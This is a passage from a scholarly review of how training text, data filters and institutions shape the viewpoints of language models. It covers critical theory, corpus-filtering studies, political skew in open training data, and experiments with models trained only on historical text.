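| Conversation | The user | A requested stance or role | The answers drift, or the user breaks the safeguards |

Each layer inherits from the one below, and developers often try to cover up what has been inherited. Murray-Rust and colleagues call it a rupture when older material shows through, such as when a model repeats a passage word for word from training text it supposedly does not store. In a collapse, readers can no longer infer anything about an answer's content from its tone, such as when a model seems to be advising a user but is only agreeing.

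The published information also differs across the three-way split. Companies publicly state their intentions at almost every layer. Published information about the makers mostly concerns people in weak positions, such as raters, and reports of how models behave tend to come from outside the companies.

The claim that general use has no standard is too strong. If a chatbot describes sign languages as mere gestures without grammar, linguists can show that this is wrong without identifying the position behind the answer. Positionality is more useful when every sentence in an answer is true and the problem is which facts were selected. But it cannot settle which selection is best, because every answer comes from some position, and describing a position does not show a fault in it.

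It is also unclear how much of a position the model itself has. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which the framing of the task explained about 90% of the variation in answers to a political questionnaire, which fits their view that position belongs to the whole stack. Their account would be hard to defend if answers varied as much between identical runs as between different corpora, prompts and applications, because there would be no stable position to describe.

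### A view from everywhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026). Neuman starts from the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics answered that nobody can set these aside. Neuman suggests that a language model might instead reach impartiality by drawing on many perspectives. It has no class, race or childhood of its own, but it has learned how many kinds of people write and argue, so it may offer a "view from everywhere".

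Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists four processes that could make a model sound impartial:

- It reasons as Rawls wanted, ignoring identity and protecting the worst-off.
- It averages the opinions in its corpus.
- It repeats the outlook of dominant institutions, especially educated, English-language, professional ones.
- Post-training has rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion.

Because all four can produce the same prose, Neuman proposes tests that vary the information given to the model. Suppose one policy gives 10 units of income to ninety people in a hundred and 2 units to the other ten, while another gives everyone 8. Someone with an equal chance of being each person expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 units under the first policy, and prefers it if only the average matters. The economist John Harsanyi drew that conclusion from the veil. Rawls's principle favours the second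 policy, because the worst-off get 8 units instead of 2. A model could also pick the second because it has learned to call equal shares fair, so Neuman would repeat the problem with and without the veil, and with invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans". If the model's answer for Orins differs from its answer for a real group in the same circumstances, it is responding to the label.

Haraway rejected the idea of vision "from everywhere" in 1988, calling it as much a god trick as vision from nowhere. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that developers sample the supposed "everywhere" through one corpus, one group of raters and one company's rules, and they call the result "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* instead describes models as having a wider scope than any person could, but no recognisable cultural standpoint.

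The disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest. Neuman accepts that rich and well-connected people produce more of the text, that outsiders write much of what a corpus contains about marginalised groups, and that a corpus shouldn't be thought of as trillions of equal votes. His third process is very close to what Murray-Rust and colleagues believe is happening. Neuman's draft describes his tests but reports no results. The cross-country evaluation that Lakel cites found that models' values leaned towards those of a few Western countries, which for now favours the "somewhere" view.

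### Categories that become infrastructure

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, start from Foucault but study the daily work of building and maintaining classifications, which he mostly left aside. They define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes follow one consistent principle, do not overlap, and cover everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met all three conditions.

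Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that health officials use to record illnesses and causes of death. The list had to serve doctors, statisticians and insurers in countries that disagreed about what a disease is. Some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death, so the World Health Organization let officials record such a death under "non-existent disease". Doctors find death certificates boring and tend to reuse favourite codes. In some countries they give one cause to the family and another to the statisticians, so a suicide can be recorded as a stroke on the public form.

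Once hospitals, insurers and software all depend on a set of codes, changing the codes becomes slow and expensive, and most users stop noticing them. Bowker and Star call such a system infrastructure. Such a system can also restrict people's lives. From 1950, apartheid South Africa put everyone into one of four racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and study. More than 100,000 people appealed against their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the twisting of a life between categories that do not fit it.

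Bowker and Star don't treat classification as always harmful. Nurses in Iowa drew up a list of 336 nursing tasks because hospital records included their work in the price of the room instead of listing it separately. The list made the work visible, but it also made nurses easier to monitor. Bowker and Star conclude that nobody can predict a classification simply from the interests of the people behind it.

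In their book, they also report the anthropologist Allan Young's finding that psychiatrists often used the categories of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* to communicate with one another and with accounting departments without believing in them. Counts of those categories in clinical text would therefore partly measure billing practice. A model trained on such text could inherit a category from writers who did not believe in it.

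If Bowker and Star are right, outdated categories should last longest where a model writes forms, spreadsheets and database fields, because institutions record their categories in those genres. A model might explain in an essay why a category is obsolete and still put it in a form. Finding obsolete categories equally often in both genres would count against this account. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) gives a reason to expect a difference, arguing that a language model reproduces the recurrent structures of past writing, including its genres and classifications, and adapts them to the context. Cabitza and Colombo also insist on studying the whole practice in which people prompt, check and use the text. For example, a racial category in a draft form has little effect until a clinic adopts the form.

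Some inherited assumptions are about what exists, and institutions may never have written them down. In *Ontologies in Design*, Nava Haghighi and colleagues (2025) describe asking ChatGPT for a picture of a tree. It produced roots only after Haghighi added that everything in the world is connected. They take the default picture as evidence of an assumption that a tree is a separate object. A simpler explanation is that roots are underground and photographs rarely show them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether the model still leaves out an object's relations to other things when they are as visible as the object.

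### Ranking speech and speakers

Sociolinguists use "language ideology" to mean beliefs about language that also justify a social order. In an early account, "Language Structure and Linguistic Ideology" (1979), the linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein argued that the beliefs speakers use to explain or justify how their language works can change the language. Later scholars paid more attention to social rank, and argued that people who rank forms of speech are also ranking the speakers. Judith Irvine and Susan Gal, in "Language Ideology and Linguistic Differentiation" (2000), describe how this happens. Listeners take a feature of speech as a sign of the speaker's nature, for instance by hearing a drawl as a sign of a slow mind, and they overlook whatever does not fit. Irvine and Gal show that nineteenth-century European linguists did both in Senegal, taking the supposed simplicity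 of the Sereer language as a sign of a simple people and drawing language maps that ignored how many languages each person spoke.

African American English shows why such rankings do not follow from the quality of the language. "She be working" means that she usually works, while "she working" means that she is working now. This distinction follows regular grammatical rules, and standard English does not mark it in the same way. A teacher who corrects the first sentence is enforcing one variety's rules on another. An employer who reads the same sentence may decide that the writer is careless.

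A model could learn the ranking of language varieties both from the frequency of the standard variety, which editors and schools have made the most common in print, and from the many texts that call other varieties wrong. Filtering training data can strengthen the effect. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite the C4 web corpus, whose makers tried to remove harmful text and removed African American English along with it.

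A method from social psychology can test for the ranking. In 1960 Wallace Lambert and colleagues played recordings to listeners in Montreal, who did not know that the same bilingual speakers were reading both the English and the French passages. Listeners, including French speakers, rated the readers more highly on many traits when the passage was in English. A researcher can test a model in a similar way by giving it the same message in two language varieties and asking it what the writer is like.

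A lower rating for the less common variety would not by itself prove language ideology, because models often handle rare text less well. The researcher should therefore add an equally rare but prestigious variety, such as the formal prose of a century ago. If the model rated both rare varieties equally low, rarity would explain the result. If language ideology were the cause, the model would give a lower rating only to the variety whose speakers have low status.

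### Colonial records and credibility

In "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988), the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak criticised a conversation in which Foucault and Gilles Deleuze said that oppressed people know their situation well and can speak for themselves. She thought this claim let intellectuals present themselves as neutral listeners and ignore their own part in deciding what others would hear. Her term "subaltern" refers to people so cut off from institutions that nobody in authority records or answers what they say.

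Spivak's case against trusting the archive comes from an earlier essay, "The Rani of Sirmur" (1985). The Rani's husband ruled in the Himalayan hills until the British removed him from power. Spivak searched the East India Company's records for the Rani and found that she appears mainly when officials needed her to act as regent for her young son so that they could secure the territory. A historian can learn a good deal from these documents about the Company's plans, but very little about what she wanted. Collecting more of the same documents would teach the historian more about the officials. Likewise, a larger corpus may make a language model's account of colonised people more detailed without bringing it closer to their own account.

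Researchers could test this by adding colonial records to one model's training corpus and the same amount of oral history, told by descendants, to another's, then asking historians and descendants to check what each model writes. If the two models made the same mistakes, the source of the text would matter less than Spivak thought. Her strongest claim, that the subaltern cannot speak, is harder to test, because no evidence could refute it if anyone who manages to be heard no longer counts as subaltern.

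Communities can also keep control of their own text. Murray-Rust and colleagues point to Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that builds language models under a licence that treats the corpus as a treasure in the community's care. Such projects may give better descriptions, but they also let the community refuse uses of its text, which no improvement in a general-purpose model would do.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker examined a similar problem in everyday conversation. Her *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways to wrong people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener believes someone less because of prejudice, as the jury does with Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack a shared concept for what has happened to them because their group had little part in forming society's shared concepts. Fricker's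 example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women experienced it but had no common name for it.

A model could learn to discount some people's accounts from text that treats similar witnesses as unreliable. It could also learn to describe harassment as flirting from text written before the concept of harassment existed, even if no writer in the corpus distrusted any particular woman. Treating witnesses more fairly would not correct that description. A model that gave equal weight to equal evidence whoever the speaker was, and named the harm correctly in accounts that avoid the modern term, would have inherited neither problem.

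Murray-Rust and colleagues apply Fricker's theory in reverse, arguing that chatbots receive too much credibility. Whether chatbots do has to be checked subject by subject, because one that is usually right about drug interactions deserves to be believed about them. Fricker thought excess credibility does not usually wrong the person who receives it. The risk is to people who know better than the chatbot, if it contradicts them and listeners believe it instead.

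Writing in *AI & Society* in 2026, Theodoros Kouros combines Foucault with postcolonial theory to argue that bias in language models is an effect of the institutions that develop them, not a malfunction. He pays particular attention to training on human feedback, which turns certain people's judgements of what is "helpful" or "appropriate" into a general standard. This plausibly explains how a local norm could spread, but it does not show that the norm is colonial. That would require evidence about who the raters were, what the company told them, and whether other raters would have chosen differently.

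### Who owns the land

Suppose someone asks a model trained only on legal text written before 1992 who owns the gardens on Mer, an island in the Torres Strait. It would probably answer that most of the island is Crown land. That was the position in Australian law at the time, although Meriam families on the island had long divided the land into plots and passed them down. In June 1992 the High Court recognised their title in *Mabo v Queensland*, which changed the correct legal answer even though no garden had changed hands.

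A standpoint theorist would notice that the old answer suits someone who wants to lease the land, tax it or sue over it. A researcher who started from the families who worked the plots would ask how the Crown came to own land it had never cultivated. Haraway objected to treating whatever people study as a mere resource, so on her view even "who owns it?" may be too narrow a question about a place. Murray-Rust and colleagues would ask which layer produced the answer. In an application for property lawyers, the developer may rightly use the system prompt to request the registered title. If a general chatbot gives the same answer, that answer reflects a position the user may not have wanted.

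Bowker and Star would look at the land register, which typically has a box for the owner of each parcel and may have none for duties to relatives or seasonal fishing rights. They observe that the official classification of a region affects later economic decisions and is hard to change. Their theory implies that a model could learn to describe the Meriam claim accurately in prose and still omit it from a spreadsheet of owners.

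A sociolinguist would look for evidence in a model's wording. The model may write that the state "owns" the land and that the families "claim" it or have "traditional ties" to it. Before 1992 this wording matched the law. If a model still used it for land where courts have recognised native title, it would be repeating a distinction that no longer has a legal basis there. The researcher could also write one family's account in both legal English and Torres Strait Creole, and test whether the model rates the two versions as equally credible.

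Spivak would ask who wrote the records and why the islanders appear in them. Fricker would ask whether officials disbelieved the families, or whether the law had no concept that fitted what they were describing. The second possibility is serious because Australian courts had no doctrine of native title before *Mabo*. A judge who believed all of the families' testimony could still have found no legal category for it.

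The registered owner is the right answer for someone seeking permission to build, and a lawyer might say it is usually what people want to know. The critics' case is stronger when the user asks whose land it is, who has looked after it or who was there first, and the model still answers from the register. The critics would disagree about the remedy. Standpoint theorists would bring the families into the research, Bowker and Star would redesign the record to hold more than one kind of claim, and a sociolinguist would change how readers and models evaluate the families' speech. Spivak's argument is a reason to doubt all three remedies as long as other people decide what to do with the families' words.

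## Studies of the training text: who wrote it and what the filters keep

Foucault and his critics both give reasons to expect that a training corpus contains far more text by some writers than by others. Researchers can check this where developers have published their training text or described a filter in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

### What the GPT-3 filter rewarded

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 from the published description. Their examples of good text were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a book collection and a public copy of WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had recommended. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish these examples from 240 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl.

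A classifier of this kind counts the words and short phrases on a page, multiplies each count *x*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, and turns the sum into a probability of high quality:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ))

Roughly speaking, a phrase gets a positive weight if it is more common in the good examples than on ordinary web pages. The rebuilt filter classified 92% of unseen test documents correctly.

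Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers, and used each school's ZIP code to attach census figures. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher for each 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree, each 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, or each doubling of local house prices. Larger schools also scored higher. Each effect is small, but these features tend to occur together. The regression predicts a gap of seven to eight points between two schools if one's area has an urban share 50 points higher, a share of adults with degrees 34 points higher, and house prices four times as high. But the school and area features together explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores, so many papers from poor rural schools must score above papers from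 rich urban ones.

The classifier's scores vary with topic and style, and its input does not include house prices. In a separate analysis of 10,000 student opinion pieces, a piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Each doubling in length added nine points, and writing in the first or second person took off five. Students in wealthier areas may therefore score higher because they write more like professional journalists, at length and about national affairs. The analysis of schools did not control for topic, so it cannot show whether two articles on the same subject from different areas would get different scores.

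The good examples came from a narrow group of writers. In the copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. Women and rural people have long been underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors. Seven of the ten people mentioned most on English Wikipedia are US presidents.

Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference in score between outlets with a good record for accuracy and outlets with a poor one. This weakens the defence that the filter favours professional text because such text is more reliable. They also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The scores varied far more with the question the candidate had answered than with the examiners' mark, and essays about advertising scored much higher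 than essays about travelling in a group. These results give some support to the Foucauldian view that deference can follow the manner of authoritative writing rather than its accuracy. The support is limited because a model trained on the filtered text can still learn from its content which sources tend to be right.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country from these descriptions, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six filters measured quality and four checked whether the page was in English. For most of the filters, they simulated a strict policy, which keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages, and a lenient one, which drops only the bottom tenth. A filter that took no account of topic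 would keep 10% of the pages on every topic under the strict policy and remove 10% under the lenient one.

The rebuilt GPT-3 filter kept 27% of pages from news and media sites under the strict policy and removed 33% of home inspectors' pages under the lenient one. A filter that used only Wikipedia as its example of good text favoured universities, film and music instead. The filters therefore selected largely for the topics covered by their examples of good text. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also scored slightly higher on all five quality filters that use a trained model.

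Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages did better with the filters than organisations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay for editing. One common set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, and nearly all the filters showed the same gap between sites on the same topic. Many of the organisations in the lowest-scoring topics were businesses with short, repetitive product pages, so the result is weak evidence about clinics or courts.

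A country's wealth did not predict its pages' scores either. Location affected filtering mainly through language detection. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detectors misclassified the names of people, places and products as foreign words.

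*AboutMe* therefore does not directly support the claim that filters are more likely to keep what institutions write about a group than what its members write. Testing that claim would require pairs of texts of equal length on the same subject, such as a clinic's leaflet about a condition and a patient's account of living with it.

### Dialect and harmful text

Evidence about African American English comes closer to that test. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Data Caricatures* that the dialect appears in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of pages that a classifier judged educational. They also compared how 16 filters scored web pages in this dialect and in the English associated with white Americans, and found that 13 were more likely to remove the dialect. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their good examples,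 which is odd given the results for school newspapers.

The comparison depends on an unreliable program for identifying African American English. When native speakers checked a sample of its choices in another corpus, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the pages it rated most likely to contain it. Many of the wrongly chosen pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a sensible filter would drop, so some of the apparent bias against the dialect could come from filters removing junk. The native speakers' judgements are better evidence. They thought 51% of the pages in the C4 web corpus that did contain the dialect were unlikely to be by someone who speaks it. A few were marketing posts by companies. A model trained on C4 could therefore learn much of the dialect from imitations.

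Developers use a different kind of filter to remove hateful or sexual text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four of these on sentences from Common Crawl. A blocklist of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people, while a list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences that mention cisgender people. The rates are this high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are a poor guide to how much text a developer would lose overall. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which probably raised the figure.

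### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now filter pages by a language model's rating instead of by their similarity to Wikipedia. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the grades. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of the parent corpus's 15 trillion tokens. *IMU-1* (2026) used the same classifier to filter data for a small model, requiring a score above 2.75 early in training and above 3.2 later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a filter that works in much the same way.

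The choice of training text affects what a model is good at. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests, while models trained on DCLM, which has more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. The developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

Filters that select text for educational value rely on a category that schools made. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a Romanian web corpus was at primary or middle-school level. Filtering for educational value removed most of the preschool and primary-school text and raised the share of more advanced material. English-language judgements of quality also spread to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes one method that uses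 machine translation and the combined scores of English classifiers to train a single filter for 17 languages. Speakers of those languages may get better models, but their own writers and teachers have had little say in what counts as a good page.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues addressed part of the problem that *AboutMe* identified by sorting web pages into 24 topics before ranking them. They then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, so a home inspector's page is ranked against pages on similar subjects instead of against the news. The developers still favor some topics over others, but they do so at a later step, when they decide how much of each topic to use.

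### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the text that remains after filtering. They started with Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, because its developers had published the text for every stage of training. Its pretraining corpus takes up 22 terabytes, too much to classify in full, so they used reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample of fixed size in a single pass and gives every document the same chance of selection. A Llama model then labelled each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

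| Olmo 2 training text | Documents classified | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference judgements | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

In 2026 Ceron and colleagues revised the study, using newer classifiers and adding Olmo 3 and two older corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile. They found that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to about 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, and that the skew was again stronger in post-training text.

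The left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Olmo 2's pretraining text came from different kinds of sources. Major news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%, counting only the 25 most common websites. The *Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the largest left-leaning sources. Right-leaning newspapers and magazines such as the *Telegraph* and *National Review* appeared less often than online communities such as FreeRepublic.

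This difference was wider in the midtraining text, which the developers had filtered more strictly. Major news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents there but only 1% of the right-leaning ones. Besides blogs, the right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian. The ratio of left to right hardly changed between the two stages, so the ratio alone would not reveal this shift. A model trained on this text would be exposed to left-leaning views more often from established institutions and to right-leaning views more often from private individuals or campaigning groups. For a theory about who may speak with authority, this difference in sources matters at least as much as the ratio.

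The documents also appealed to different authorities. On climate change, left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific findings, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and the risks of rapid regulation. These descriptions are based on summaries that GPT-5 wrote from the openings of at most 300 documents in each group.

### From corpus to model

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers. They chose eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the supporting documents, *S*, and the opposing documents, *O*, and calculated a stance score of (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), which runs from −1 to 1. In Olmo 2's pretraining text, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, a score of 0.60. In the example answers, 304 supported it and 9 opposed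 it, a score of 0.94.

The researchers measured the models' stances using statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, which help people compare their views with those of political parties. Olmo 2's responses favoured more welfare spending, environmental protection and liberal social policy, opposed restrictions on migration, and were close to neutral on law and order. In the revised study, the correlation between the stances in the training text and those of the models was 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. For Pythia, an older open model trained on the Pile, it was 0.66, which is not statistically significant.

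With eight issues, even a correlation of 0.88 is imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single model and corpus would run from about 0.46 to 0.98.

A more serious problem is that the corpora resemble one another. Across the four pretraining corpora in the revised study, the stance scores had an average correlation of 0.96. A model that matches its own corpus will therefore match the other three nearly as well, so the match cannot show that the model's stances came from its training text. Ceron and colleagues suggest that political leanings form during pretraining, but pretraining and post-training text lean the same way on most of the issues, which makes their effects hard to separate. They describe their findings as correlations and call for further work on causes. Training new models on altered corpora would be a better way to test for causes.

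They also assume that the small share of documents with a clear leaning influences a model's politics more than the neutral remainder does. This is plausible but untested. A model might instead come to favour climate action from training on thousands of physics papers that never mention a policy.

The classifiers are language models too, so they may share the leanings they are meant to measure. In the revised study, Ceron and colleagues combined two of them, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. On news articles labelled by human experts, each classifier alone identified about half of the left-leaning articles and about 70% of the right-leaning ones. Each labelled most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. This could happen if the classifiers treated moderately left-leaning text as the norm, but the left-leaning articles in the test may also have been milder. If the classifiers made the same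 errors on web pages, the true skew would be larger than reported. Mistakes on neutral pages could distort the count in either direction. In the Olmo 2 pretraining sample, wrongly labelling 1% of the neutral documents as political would add about 2,800 documents to the political count, more than half the number labelled right-leaning.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents by news outlet. Of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining text that they could match to an outlet with a known leaning, 84.6% came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list leaned left, so the share would have been 79% even if every outlet had contributed equally. They also counted only documents that the classifiers had labelled left or right, so the classifiers' errors can still affect the result.

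The researchers applied the categories "left" and "right" to the text, taking them from American party politics. They instructed the classifiers to look for Democratic and Republican viewpoints, and gave "death tax" as a sign of the right and "estate tax" as a sign of the left, although "estate tax" is the tax's ordinary legal name. Everything else counted as neutral. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this puts centrist arguments in the same class as text with no political content. A position that rejects the terms of an American dispute would probably be classed as neutral too, along with computer code and arithmetic. The study therefore cannot test whether models leave out such positions more often than their training corpus does. It was also not designed to identify text from state-controlled media, which is present in web corpora too.

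*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in all 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training text with how two Olmo models rank their popularity. The rankings come from repeatedly asking each model which of two names is more popular. They had a correlation of 0.74 with the counts for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. Wikipedia page views followed the counts about as closely (0.76), so the overall result does not separate exposure in the text from fame in the world. Among the rarest names, page views hardly followed the counts (0.10), while the models' rankings still did to some extent (0.28 and 0.31). This suggests that the models' popularity judgements depend partly on the text itself, though the correlations are weak among these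 names, where the effect of the text is easiest to separate from fame.

Models can absorb such patterns without copying sentences. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 26,000 answers to moral questions with open training text and found a word-for-word overlap of only about 3%. Searching a corpus for a model's sentences will therefore miss most of what the model learned from it.

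### Closed models

Outside researchers cannot do any of this work on the models that most people use, because the makers disclose little about the training text. An outsider can download Common Crawl but cannot find out which pages a company kept, how often it repeated them, which books or news archives it added, or how it told its raters to judge answers. Ceron and colleagues think their findings plausibly extend to other models unless the developers filter their training text very differently, which outsiders also cannot check.

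## Training experiments: what changes when the text changes

Ceron and colleagues found that models' political stances matched their training text, but this match could not show that the text caused the stances. Experiments that change the text come closer to showing a cause, and the most drastic of them leave out everything written after a certain date.

### Models trained only on old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages.

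Much of the testing measured surprise, in bits per byte of text (a byte is roughly one letter). The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs. Levine and colleagues gave the model talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie needs 41% more bits per byte for text from after its cutoff than for text from before it. Llama 3.1, a modern model, needs 42% more after its own cutoff in 2023. Surprise therefore shows roughly where a model's training text ends, but it doesn't measure what the model has learned about women or empire.

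A test by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, comes closer to measuring viewpoint. They wrote 866 questions and took nearly all the answers from 187 texts of 1831–1930. One question asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India. The correct answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who credits Indians. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial government report, which credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model has to match the answer to the writer as well as to the period.

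On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. When the answer was a longer passage suited to a particular writer, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. Style explains part of the gap, because a model trained on the web assigns higher probability to modern phrasing whatever the opinion. Since talkie still chose wrongly on three quarters of the longer passages, training on old text evidently does not give a model a single "1930" point of view, or the ability to tell one writer's position from another's.

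The twin models differ in more than the date of their training text. Software had to transcribe the old pages from scans, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Some later text also got into the training data, so talkie has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. To make a chat version, the developers used etiquette manuals and encyclopedias as example answers, but they also used Claude, a 2026 model, to judge the replies. After this stage, an earlier, smaller talkie answered in lists. The version before post-training is therefore better evidence about the old text.

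*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compares a 1930 model with a modern one on contested moral questions. The researchers kept only questions about things that readers in both 1930 and today would recognise, and worded them without moral vocabulary. They had no 1930s survey on these topics to check the answers against, so they treat the answers as evidence about the model's "voice" and not about what people believed at the time.

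In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The largest, with 349 million parameters, was asked when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. Kocur also prompted two of the models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the period. The smaller one produced a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and made up its figures, counting 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province.

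The prompt for those two sample columns named the topic, so they show that the models can reproduce the period's antisemitic press, but not how often they do so unprompted. To estimate that, Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model brought up such a group in 320 of them, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged three to be prejudiced. If that share held for all 320, about 1% of the 2,577 continuations would be prejudiced, but with so few readings the share among the 320 could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Five modern language models that classified a similar set gave rates that differed more than sixfold.

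The prejudice also comes from a narrower source than the nineteenth century as a whole. Four fifths of Kocur's text comes from the digital collection of one library in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. A corpus of letters or court testimony from the same decades might have produced a different model.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows the effect of a single institution more directly. Liu trained small models of identical design on Classical Chinese text and tested them on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled in 1914–27. For the model with a nominal cutoff of 1840, events after 1840 were 33% more surprising than events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. Adding later court records to the corpus cut this gap to 16%. The two models began to diverge in the 1820s rather than in 1840, because the court chronicles in the original corpus stop in 1820 and the court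 did not compile those for the next reign until 1856. The limit of the model's knowledge therefore followed the court's record-keeping more closely than the date Liu had chosen. This is good evidence that one institution's text changes what a model can predict, though Liu did not test whether it also changes how the model sorts people or whom it treats as an authority.

### Asking a modern model to write from the past

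Training a model from scratch on period books is expensive, but it can reproduce the prose of the period better than prompting a modern model, which is much easier. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose then estimated when each continuation was written. Its estimates for GPT-4o clustered in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty example passages instead of one did not help. Its estimates for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, were nearly the same as those for the real passages.

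Tuning worked better. After further training on about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini also fooled the dating program. A harder test used 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One described Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another described beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. Expert readers saw four answers to a question and were asked to pick the one from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If tuning had removed every trace of the present, they would have picked the tuned model's answer about as often as the real passage.

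Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on period text. Their test does not show what made the tuned model's output recognizable, which could have been a moral assumption, a fact or a turn of phrase. They had first asked experts to rate answers one at a time, but the experts agreed only moderately, partly because they had to decide "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

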